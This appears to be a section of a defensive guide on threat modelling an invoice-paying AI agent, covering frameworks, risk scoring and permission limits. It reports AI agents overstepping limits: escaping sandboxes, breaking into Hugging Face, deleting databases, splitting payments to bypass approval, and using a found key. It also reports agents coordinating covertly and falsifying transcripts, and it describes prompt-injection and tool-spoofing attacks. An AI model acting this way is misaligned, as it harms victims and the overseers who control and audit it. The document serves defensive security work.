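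*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) applies MAESTRO in detail to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets an agent shop and pay for a person under digitally signed authorisations called mandates. The paper lists 48 threats to the protocol. No complete public deployment existed, so the researchers built their own test system and attacked that.

In one of their attacks, a user asks for a camera at no more than $50. A sub-agent should object if a proposed authorisation exceeds the user's request, but a change to its prompt has loosened that rule. The merchant's catalogue states that a $50 purchase may need headroom up to $80, and the merchant's quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The shopping agent uses this quotation to prepare an authorisation for up to $80, payable to anyone. The user is told the higher limit is headroom for the checkout,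 gets no warning, and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

The signatures protect the transaction from the moment of signing, but the merchant acted before then. The employee who approves the invoice agent's larger payments is in the same position as this user. She can refuse what looks wrong, but a supplier's text has influenced what she sees. Aviv and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that the approval screen show the exact maximum and clearly indicate when a restriction, such as a named payee, is missing. This would help her too.

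### OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS

Catalogues of known attacks help a team list threats it might not have thought of itself, and two of the most useful for agents come from OWASP. The longer one, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, began with fifteen numbered threats. One of them is overwhelming the people who supervise an agent, which a team using only the six STRIDE types would be unlikely to think of. For example, an attacker could send dozens of invoices for just over €5,000 on the last afternoon of the month, so that the approver releases them with barely a glance.

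*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced the shorter list in December 2025. Written as a checklist for the invoice agent, the list might read as follows.

| Category | Question for the team |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Can text in an invoice change what the agent is trying to do? |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | What harm can the agent do with payment requests that are valid in form? |
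| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Which of its credentials would work for tasks other than invoices? |
| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | Who can change the currency tool or the harness's libraries? |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Does anything run code that came from a PDF or from the model? |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Who can get a note into memory, and how long does it stay? |
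| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | How does the harness know that the figures came from the PDF sub-agent? |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | If one exchange rate is wrong, how many payments go out before anyone notices? |
| ASI09 Exploitation of human trust | Does the approver see the invoice itself or only the agent's account of it? |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Would anyone notice if the agent did something that nobody had asked for? |

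The team should write out the names as well as the codes, because unofficial cross-references attach some of the same codes to different categories. It should also read the definitions, which are sometimes broader than the names. In the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, for example, tool misuse can result from an ambiguous prompt or excessive permissions as well as from poisoned input, so it can happen without an attacker.

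Sotiropoulos and colleagues present the list as a response to real incidents, and they name a case for six of the ten categories. Their example of goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, send data out of the organisation that used it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide by the security vendor Cycode, describes the attack as "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything. The invoice agent is also designed to run without a click, since an incoming email is enough to start it.

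The example of tool misuse is Amazon Q, a coding assistant that had more than 950,000 installations, according to Cycode. An attacker compromised it and used its legitimate tools for destructive purposes. The companies that had installed it could equally have classed this as a supply chain attack, because it reached them through a product they trusted. Two further cases are an exploit involving GitHub's connection to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to agents, and an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. The example of a rogue agent is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database during a freeze on changes.

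These cases show that such attacks and failures can happen in products people use, but not how often they happen. Four categories, including cascading failures and the exploitation of human trust, have no named case. A team should not treat the order of the list as a ranking of the threats to its own agent.

Poisoned tools can also be much harder to notice than in the Amazon Q case. In another attack on their test system, Aviv and colleagues had two competing shops share a layer of tools. One shop registered a tool with a name very similar to the genuine quotation tool's, and some requests went to it. It returned correct quotations, so nothing looked wrong, but it collected the identifiers of live transactions. The shop could then use these to call tools reserved for the payment side. The researchers recommend tying each tool name to the one server that may answer it. The invoice agent's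 owner could do the same for the currency tool.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It arranges them by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz point out that ATLAS has no procedure for assessing a system. Its strength is describing an attack as a sequence. EchoLeak, for example, starts with a hidden prompt, continues when an assistant reads and obeys it, and ends with data leaving the organisation. A defender can try to interrupt the sequence at any step, and a tester can rehearse it. For the invoice agent, the sequence would start with an email and end with a payment or an overlong request to the currency tool.

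### Three methods on one company's system

In July 2026 Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods, all from 2024, to a small company's real system. Their study is more useful than most papers on these methods, which demonstrate a method on an example its inventors chose. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and uses language models to help write market reports for those customers. It takes similar inputs to the invoice agent but produces reports instead of payments.

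The first method, the AI-as-a-Service framework, applies STRIDE to groups of assets such as data and models. The second, ADMIn, sorts attacks by whether they target datasets, models or inputs. The third, a software tool called ThreatFinderAI, adds AI parts such as prompts to the data flow diagram and draws on ATLAS and another public catalogue. The researchers applied each method themselves, then checked the results against the ten categories of OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications. That list is separate from the agentic list and older than it.

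All three methods found threats of data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive use of computing resources. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI found prompt injection in all four processes the researchers examined. The AI-as-a-Service framework did not find it in any of them, although the system's main input is email from outside. None of the three methods found any threats in the categories of supply chain or excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more permissions or independence than its task needs.

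Excessive agency is probably the more serious gap for an agent. A badly controlled report writer produces a bad report, which somebody may notice before acting on it. The invoice agent's permissions determine how much money it can pay out, so a threat list that omitted them would omit the €5,000 limit and everything that depends on it.

Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest marks on all seven questions, including the effort of regular use. They gave every method its lowest marks for threats that involve both people and technology. One developer wrote that "prompt injection was a real eye-opener". Others asked for templates, a short training session and a link to their existing task tracker.

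Only seven developers took part, all from one team. They had read a report on the results but had not applied any of the methods themselves, so their marks for effort are guesses. The study covers one system, and the researchers had to judge which OWASP category each threat belonged to. It did not include MAESTRO, because the search covered papers from established academic venues and Huang published MAESTRO as a blog post. The gaps in the three methods are therefore not evidence for or against MAESTRO.

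### Whether STRIDE fails for agents

Most criticism of STRIDE comes from people who propose alternatives to it. Huang accepts it as a starting point but argues that it struggles with autonomous behaviour and does not explicitly address interactions between agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, claims that STRIDE, OWASP's lists and PASTA (a seven-stage method built around the attacker's point of view) cannot trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tool use.

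Bishop Fox disagrees, arguing that STRIDE still works and that AI instead "breaks the idea that systems have fixed roles". If that were the only problem, a better diagram of the system would solve it.

A diagram that shows who can write each piece of text solves much of this problem. Anyone who uses it to consider elevation of privilege at the payment interface will ask whether a supplier can cause a payment. Every threat in the chain that starts with the currency tool has a place on the diagram and fits a STRIDE type.

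But a diagram cannot supply knowledge that the team lacks. A developer who has never heard of prompt injection may see nothing unusual in an arrow from a mailbox to a model. The STRIDE-based framework in the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues missed prompt injection, and one developer first learned of it in 2026. The study also cites an experiment by Mbaka and colleagues in which written descriptions of a system and its threats were sometimes more useful than data flow diagrams for judging whether an analysis was complete.

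Some threats have no obvious place on any diagram, such as an approver who is too tired to read the fortieth request, or a model that behaves slightly differently after an update.

The sources give less support to the claim that an agent team should abandon STRIDE for MAESTRO. Aviv and colleagues produced an impressive list with MAESTRO, but they are specialists, and much of the detail came from their own additions, such as dividing each payment into five phases and comparing five ways to deploy the protocol. They grouped the finished list by what each attack corrupts and kept MAESTRO's seven layers as labels.

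They also compared their list with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to write STRIDE threat models. This compares an expert's list with a machine's, so it can't show which method serves ordinary teams better. To find that out, someone would have to give the same agent to several teams, assign them different methods, and count the threats each team missed. None of these works reports such an experiment.

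Until someone tests this, it seems reasonable to assume that STRIDE's threat types are good enough for agents, but that the materials and methods usually used with them are not. STRIDE needs a diagram that shows who wrote each piece of content, a catalogue of attacks on agents, and a deliberate search for threats that chain together.

Ordinary software faults are still a reason to keep STRIDE. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences and stress that systems built on language models inherit the threats of common software. They mention a fault in an open-source component of ChatGPT that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details without any prompt. A team that looked only for attacks specific to AI would miss a similar fault in the invoice agent's harness.

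### Which methods to combine

The choice of method depends on what the agent reads and what it can do. STRIDE alone is enough if replacing the agent with an ordinary program would leave the threats unchanged, as in Bishop Fox's simplest flight-booking example.

The invoice agent needs a more thorough analysis because it reads strangers' text and can move money. Its team should apply STRIDE to every flow in the diagram first, then go through the agentic Top 10 to look for threats it missed. A team that starts with the Top 10 tends to find one threat for each category and stop looking.

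MAESTRO is worth using when an agent has lasting memory, relies on parts that other companies control, or works with other agents. The invoice agent meets the first two conditions. Its team has already covered most of MAESTRO's seven layers with STRIDE, so the team can use the layers as a quick check for missing parts and spend its time on the third step, searching for threats that cross layers. If the company trained its own model, the 2021 version of STRIDE-AI would be a useful addition. ATLAS is most helpful later, when testers need realistic attack sequences to rehearse.

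The methods overlap, so the same threat will turn up several times. Aviv and colleagues file each threat under the point where a protection first fails and treat everything after that as a consequence. They also describe who carries it out, where, with what access and for what purpose. With an owner added, the entry is short enough for the task-tracking system that the developers in the survey asked for. The entry for the payment to a false account would look like this.

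| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | The agent pays a genuine invoice into an attacker's account |
| Who | The currency tool's operator, or an intruder on its servers |
| Where it enters | The tool's description in the instruction file |
| Access needed | The ability to edit that description |
| First failure | The harness loads a changed description that nobody has reviewed |
| STRIDE types | Tampering, then elevation of privilege |
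| Top 10 categories | Supply chain vulnerabilities; memory and context poisoning |
| Consequences | A false note in memory; wrong payments until someone deletes it |
| Owner | The developer responsible for the harness, by name |

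## Threats from the agent's own uninstructed actions

Some threats have no attacker, so the attacker line used in the threat entry for the false bank account stays empty. In one such case in May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, came across mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the entire production database and its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that the company's chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user first.

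Threat modellers usually start from an adversary. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat includes events that are not malicious, so STRIDE can cover an agent's uninstructed actions. But a team that goes through its diagram asking what an attacker would do does not consider what the invoice agent would do if a genuine bill were due the next day and the approver were on holiday.

### The definition of a control incident

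US agencies gave such events a name on 16 October 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary key practices for incidents that arise while an organisation trains or evaluates agents. Their term is "SI control incident". As National Law Review sets out the definition, an event has to meet four conditions:

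- One or more agents took the action.
- The action was significant.
- It was uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it.
- It compromised a policy, control or security measure, explicit or implicit, that the operator had imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight.

A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

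A control incident originates from the AI system, whereas an ordinary cyber security incident targets a system or its information. The two can overlap, since an agent that leaves its task may break into somebody else's system. A NIST presentation uses two broader categories, attacks on AI and harm caused by AI. The second includes misuse by people and ordinary malfunction, which the definition of a control incident excludes.

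The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Operators should design their controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. They should keep agents away from monitoring systems, pause similar agents when one misbehaves, and restart only after checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The practices are mainly intended for laboratories. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA's emphasis on "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", although National Law Review notes that companies using finished agents can apply the practices too.

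### Four cases for the invoice agent

Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in a PDF, and the agent schedules a €4,800 payment that no purchase order supports. An adversary asked for this payment, not the company. The agencies treat actions that come from prompt injection as instructed, so this is a cyber security incident rather than a control incident.

A misread instruction is harder to classify. For example, a developer has told an agent to hold invoices from new suppliers until a clerk has checked them. A long-standing supplier sells its business, and the buyer sends an invoice from a new company with a new bank account. The agent finds old orders for the same goods, decides that the supplier is not new, and pays. Nobody directed it to skip the check, which was an explicit policy. The definition does not depend on whether the agent understood the rule, so this is a control incident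 if the payment was significant. The definition sets no threshold for significance, so the company has to choose its own.

The clearest case is an agent bypassing the approval limit. The agent again splits a €9,000 invoice into two payments of €4,500, but this time the invoice is genuine and due tomorrow, and the approver is away. No written rule forbids splitting an invoice, but the limit clearly implies one. The supplier receives what it is owed and nobody loses money, but the agent has removed the human check. A security team looking for intruders would probably never investigate, because the credential was valid and the payee was real.

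In the last case, the agent's payment credential has expired. The agent finds a clerk's key in an old email thread and uses it to pay. Both definitions apply, since the agent has left its task and used access that nobody gave it. If the key had opened a supplier's system, the company would have become the source of an attack on that supplier.

Some failures fit neither definition, so a team that lists only what the two definitions cover would miss them. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the security company Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop. It made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour and disrupted live business transactions. There was no attacker, and if the owner had set no spending limit, there was no control for the agent to compromise.

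### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented control incident happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset servers, took full control of at least one production machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account belonging to a customer of a second company, which the report does not name, and an application run by a customer of the hosting company Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

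| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training cannot reach the files for a spreadsheet task and tries to get round the block |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a running test; the staff on call advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken over an internal service; OpenAI takes it offline and resumes testing on 7 July |
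| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Nine days after the break-in began, and 23 days after the alert of 27 June, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The failure came after the alarms went off in June and early July, when the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn that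 agents were talking to each other or why it mattered.

OpenAI also let outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, all supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, some after recognising that it was outside their task. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to the test, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The outside team did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its repairs, so OpenAI is the only source for when it noticed what was happening.

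Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Code from one of the models ran on 15 systems. TechRadar's opinion piece, whose author sells incident response, gives disclosure delays of 72 days for Anthropic, 84 days for an OpenAI case involving Australia and about four months for Google, and also discusses an incident at Meta. The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was similar, at 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Fewer than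 a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version.

### Two objections

The first objection is that leaving out prompt injection makes the definition hard to use at the start of an incident, when nobody knows why the agent acted. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises this argument from an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, an identity security company. The investigator has an identity, a set of permissions and a list of actions, and those look the same whether a supplier planted an instruction or the agent acted without one.

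BeyondTrust sells identity management products, so its emphasis is unsurprising, but the July incident supports the point. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that sent hundreds of assignments to others. An agent that carried out one of these assignments could be classed as acting uninstructed or as directed by an adversarial source. The definition refers to "one or more" agents, so the natural reading treats the whole group as the source. That reading would be harder to defend if some of the agents had belonged to another company.

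There is still a reason to distinguish injections from uninstructed actions. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that different causes may need different investigations even when the visible results are similar. After an injection, the invoice agent's owner has to find the sender and every other message that carried the same text. After an uninstructed action, the owner has to check every other agent that runs on the same model with similar tasks. The classification is useful once the cause is known, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to do in the first hour. The company would do better with one emergency procedure for both, including a field for the cause that stays blank until there is evidence.

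The other objection, from TechRadar, is that the practices leave victims outside the laboratory "dangerously exposed". Under the practices, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. But the practices are voluntary, and operators can't notify anyone until they discover the compromise themselves. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If the invoice agent had entered a supplier's system with a key it found, the supplier would see only a valid login. Contracts can close part of this gap, and participants in a NIST workshop wanted stronger terms on incident notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. However, a contract doesn't help victims who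 have no dealings with the operator.

### Whether laboratory incidents say much about deployed agents

Most of these incidents happened under conditions unlike those in which an accounts department would run an agent. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities, and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent caused most of the damage. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the software and instructions from its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor that may exceed 100. A second model reviewing the agents' requests would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it has an interest in a favourable result.

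Incident rates from one test do not carry over to other settings. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), with no known harm. Eurasia Review warns against reading this as a failure rate for commercial products, because the institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. Lebanon24 repeats a figure of six incidents in 141,006 evaluations (about 0.004%) at one laboratory. The gap is probably due more to differences in the tests and in how incidents were counted than to differences in the models.

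Agents have failed in these ways during routine work. OpenAI's problems began in May with a spreadsheet task rather than a hacking test, when the agent could not open some linked files and kept looking for another way to finish. PocketOS's agent was also doing routine work when a credential didn't match. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July break-in, is a commercial model, although it was running with reduced safeguards. The hundredfold improvement came from OpenAI's own product software, so a company that writes its own harness cannot assume it gets the same benefit.

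Surveys of deployed agents do not establish how common the problem is. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited by IT Brew, 65% of enterprises reported at least one incident involving an agent, but that figure does not separate attacks from uninstructed actions. It seems sensible for the invoice agent's team to take the list of possible failures from the laboratories and measure how often they occur by testing its own system.

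### Treating the agent as an insider

Security teams already plan for insiders, people with valid access who do harm. The traditional example is a resentful employee who copies files before leaving. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells insider-risk software, points out in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that an insider may also be "compromised, coerced, or completely unaware" of helping an attacker. This broader definition suits agents well, because the team can describe what an insider is able to do without deciding why it would do it. One entry in the threat model then covers both an agent hijacked by prompt injection and an agent that found a shortcut on its own.

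A threat model should cover everything each credential permits. The instructions describe only what the developer wants the agent to do, and an agent that has left its task is no longer following them. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for installing software packages. The same credentials let the agents leave files for one another, which was all the access they needed to create the first message board. For the invoice agent, a comparison of its instructions with its permissions might look like this.

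| Credential | What the instructions say | What the credential permits | Threat to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read invoices | Reading every old thread; sending mail from the invoices address | The agent finds a key in a thread and uses it, or promises a supplier early payment |
| Database | Look up purchase orders; never change them | Editing orders, if nobody has made it read-only | The agent changes an order so that it matches the invoice |
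| Memory store | Keep notes on suppliers | Writing or deleting any note | A note that splitting bills "works" spreads the shortcut to later runs |
| Currency tool | Convert invoice totals | Any number of calls | A loop runs up a large bill overnight |
| Payment interface | Pay matched invoices | Any number of payments up to €5,000 each | The agent splits a bill to avoid the approver |

The second row shows why the distinction matters. The inventory entry includes "Never create or change a purchase order" as part of the agent's purpose, but that instruction is not enforced unless the database blocks such changes. Narrowing the permissions belongs with the ranking of threats, but the team can only narrow permissions it has already written down.

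The table should also include access that nobody gave the agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet. The invoice agent's team should search everything the agent can read for keys and passwords, starting with the mailbox, and list each one as if the agent already had it.

Employees who turn against a company usually have a motive, but with an agent it is more useful to look for a blocked task. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 problems in OpenAI's test, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. For each step in the data flow diagram, the team can suppose that the step fails because, for example, the order is missing, the currency tool is down or the approver does not answer. It can then list every other way the agent's access would let it finish the job. The team would find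 both the split payment and the borrowed key this way, and neither needs an attacker. The team can also give the agent a legitimate way to end a blocked task, such as putting the invoice in a queue for a clerk, though the agent may not take it.

An agent differs from an employee in a few ways. A clerk who splits one bill does it once and may worry about her job, but an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times in an hour, and every copy running on the same model may make it. An agent may also interfere with the record of what it did. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which is one reason to keep the audit trail where the agent cannot write to it. Sending a clerk home ends her access, but switching off one server may not stop an agent that holds keys to several services. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the NIST workshop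 wanted containment to follow an agent's authorisations and include revoking its credentials.

The threat list entry for the split payment therefore differs from the one for the false bank account. "Who" is the agent itself, and "Where it enters" is the blocked step that triggers the threat, here an absent approver and a bill due the next day. The entry lists the credential the agent would use and the rule it would break, even if everyone had taken that rule for granted. It also lists what would count as a near-miss, such as the interface refusing two payment requests for one invoice. The entry's owner needs the authority to stop the agent while the cause is still unknown, because on 27 June the people who received OpenAI's alert had found the right test and let it run.

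## Ranking the threats and limiting what the agent may do

The invoice agent's threat list now includes both attacks and the agent's own shortcuts. The team cannot deal with them all at once, so it ranks them to decide where to start. For each threat, the team then either limits what the agent can do or asks someone with authority to accept the risk.

### Likelihood and impact

The usual method scores each threat for likelihood and impact and multiplies the two scores. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use this formula, R = L × I, with both scores running from 1 to 5, and describe it as consistent with ISO 27005, the international guidance on information security risk. Their likelihood score depends on what an attacker needs. It is 1 for attacks that take significant resources and have no public tools, such as poisoning a model's weights, and 5 for attacks that automated tools make possible with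 minimal expertise, such as typing hostile instructions straight into a chatbot. Impact runs from 1 for a negligible loss of quality to 5 for a catastrophe, such as a leak of personal data. A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low.

They gave prompt injection against their test chatbot a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, for a critical score of 20. After adding their two defences, they lowered the likelihood to 2 and left the impact at 5, for a residual score of 10. The lower likelihood is hard to justify on their own scale, which measures how difficult an attack is to carry out. The defences made attacks fail more often, but sending a hostile email took no more skill than before. They give no rule for converting a success rate into a likelihood, so another analyst could have chosen 3 and reported a high risk instead of a medium one. They plan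 a study with several assessors to standardise the scoring.

Multiplying likelihood by impact can also give very different threats the same score. A very unlikely but ruinous threat (1 × 5) and a weekly nuisance (5 × 1) both get a low score of 5. The team should review every threat with an impact of 5 separately, whatever its total score.

Software security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, whether a user has to do anything, and how much damage it does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attack through hidden text in a supplier's PDF requires no account and no click. If the analyst rates the damage to integrity as high and finds no other damage, CVSS 3.1 gives a score of 7.5. That score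 is the same whether the agent can pay out €50,000 or €5 million.

CVSS works well for a fault in one of the harness's libraries, which has a published score and can be fixed with an update. For threats to the agent as a whole, the setting matters as much as the flaw. Moia and colleagues account for this by classifying threats by severity and by the kinds of language-model system they affect.

### Attackers who can retry for nothing

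A likelihood score works best when the attacker loses something with each attempt, as a burglar who fails to force a door has spent time and risked arrest. An attacker who sends the invoice agent a doctored PDF loses nothing if the model ignores the hidden text, because the agent processes the email as usual and nobody looks at it.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 15%, the success rate after the defences in the chatbot trial, ten attempts give the attacker an 80% chance, the same as a single attempt before the defences. At 1%, 300 emails give a 95% chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, because the same email may fail for the same reason every time, but an attacker can reword it.

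The attacker chooses how many attempts to make, so the company can't estimate the number from past experience. For prompt injection through an open mailbox, it is safer to set likelihood at 5 and work on reducing the impact. The company can still make repeated attempts harder. If the payment interface raises an alarm at the first refused payment, the finance team can block the sender before the other 299 emails arrive.

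Uninstructed actions need a different measure of likelihood because they don't depend on an attacker's skill. They depend on how often the agent runs into a blocked step, which the company can count in its own logs. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, frames agent risk in terms of capability and impact. That framing suits both kinds of threat, because the team knows what the agent can do even when it cannot predict what will trigger an action.

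### Five threats, before and after a narrower permission

The original payment credential lets the agent schedule any number of payments of up to €5,000 each. Suppose the developers change the payment interface to enforce four rules:

- The request must name an open purchase order for which the warehouse has recorded a delivery.
- The money must go to the account in the approved supplier list, which the agent cannot edit.
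- The interface adds up all payments against an order, refuses any that exceed the order's total, and requires approval once the sum passes €5,000.
- Payments without approval stop at €20,000 a day.

The scores below are invented. They use the bands from Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, but impact is measured by financial loss, from 1 for under €1,000 to 5 for above €100,000.

| Threat | Original permission | Narrower permission | Rank |
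|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a PDF leads to payments the company does not owe | 5 × 5 = 25, critical | 5 × 1 = 5, low | From 1 to 4 |
| A false note in memory sends a supplier's money to an attacker | 3 × 5 = 15, high | 3 × 2 = 6, medium | From 2 to 3 |
| The agent splits a bill to avoid the approver | 4 × 3 = 12, high | 4 × 1 = 4, low | From 3 to 5 |
| A flood of long PDFs delays genuine invoices | 5 × 2 = 10, medium | 5 × 2 = 10, medium | From 4 to 1 |
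| The currency tool's operator collects suppliers' names and prices | 3 × 3 = 9, medium | 3 × 3 = 9, medium | From 5 to 2 |

Hidden text can influence the model as often as before, but at most it can now cause an early payment for goods that have arrived. The false bank details lead to a refused request and a late payment instead of a theft. The two halves of a split bill reach the approver together. The new rules don't affect the flood of PDFs or the leak to the currency tool, so those are the next threats to address. The team could cap the number of pages the agent accepts from each sender, and have the harness strip everything but the amount and the currency codes from conversion requests.

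A text filter would reduce the likelihood of the hidden-text attack but not its impact. If the team believed that the filter cut the likelihood from 5 to 2, the score would fall to 10. If the true likelihood was 4, the score would be 20 and the threat would still be critical. With the impact held at 1, the score cannot exceed 5 even if the likelihood estimate is wrong.

The narrower permission makes other records more attractive to attackers. Anyone who can edit the approved supplier list can redirect payments, so a clerk who updates it based on an email becomes the easier target. The agent's database credential must also be read-only, or the agent could change the orders that the new rules rely on.

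### Controls in order of strength

Controls are stronger when they depend less on a model or a tired person doing the right thing.

| Control | For the invoice agent | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the capability | The agent can no longer send email | Somebody restores the permission |
| Limit the credential | The payment interface enforces the four rules | A mistake in the rules or false records behind them |
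| Require approval | A person releases larger payments | An approver who has stopped reading |
| Filter the text | A detector searches PDFs for hidden instructions | New wording |
| Instruct the model | The developer's text forbids paying unmatched invoices | Any text the model follows instead |

Lecture slides from UT Austin describe every attack as an untrusted source, such as an email or a web page, paired with a "dangerous sink" that can change or disclose something, such as a command line or a network connection. Removing a capability works so well because it removes a sink, and every attack that ends there then fails, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The invoice agent doesn't need to send email, so the team can remove that ability. The team could also have the agent list payments for a clerk to enter instead of paying anyone itself, though the company would then lose much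 of the agent's benefit.

Where the agent needs a capability, the team applies least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, argues on its security blog that this matters at least as much for agents as for older systems, because agents work faster and on a larger scale than people. In addition to the payment rules, the team could limit the invoice agent's mailbox credential to new messages in the invoices folder, so that the agent would never see the old thread that contains a clerk's key.

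Human approval ranks below both, because its quality varies with who is reviewing and the time of day. It ranks above filtering because a person can check facts against sources outside the text, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number the company already has.

Teams should prefer filters that accept only a narrow format over filters that look for bad text. A detector for suspicious phrases relies on predictions of what an attacker will write. The harness's rule that the currency tool may return only a number applies whatever the attacker writes, and is closer to a limit on a credential.

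The agent still depends on instructions for most of its routine work, such as knowing which invoices to pay, and clear wording prevents many accidental errors. Instructions rank last because the team cannot rely on them during an attack.

### Why limits outside the model are easier to assure

An auditor can check the €5,000 rule in the payment interface by reading a few lines of code and sending three test requests, for €4,999, €5,000 and €5,001. The interface applies the same comparison each time, regardless of what the supplier writes or which version of the model the agent uses.

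If the same rule appears only in the developer's instructions, those three tests show just how the model responded to three texts. The next invoice will contain different text, and some invoices will come from people trying to get the model to break the rule. The auditor can estimate how often the model follows it, but that estimate applies only to similar inputs and to the model version she tested.

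Software that makes such decisions by fixed rules is deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. AWS's security principles for agents include deterministic external controls. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests in submissions to NIST, including a deterministic layer for enforcing policy, limited credentials, and human oversight that increases with risk. Willison, who writes about AI security, quotes a stricter rule from a paper on design patterns, that developers must constrain an agent once it has read untrusted input.

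External limits cover only what someone can express as a rule. If a genuine supplier overcharges for delivery but stays within the order's total, the interface will pay. Rules also block some legitimate work. A supplier who wants a deposit before shipping has no delivery on record, so a person has to handle the payment. The company should design that exception in advance, because staff who need it every week will otherwise ask to have the rule removed.

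### The Rule of Two

Some combinations of access are more dangerous than any one permission. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) identifies three properties and allows an agent no more than two of them in one session, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

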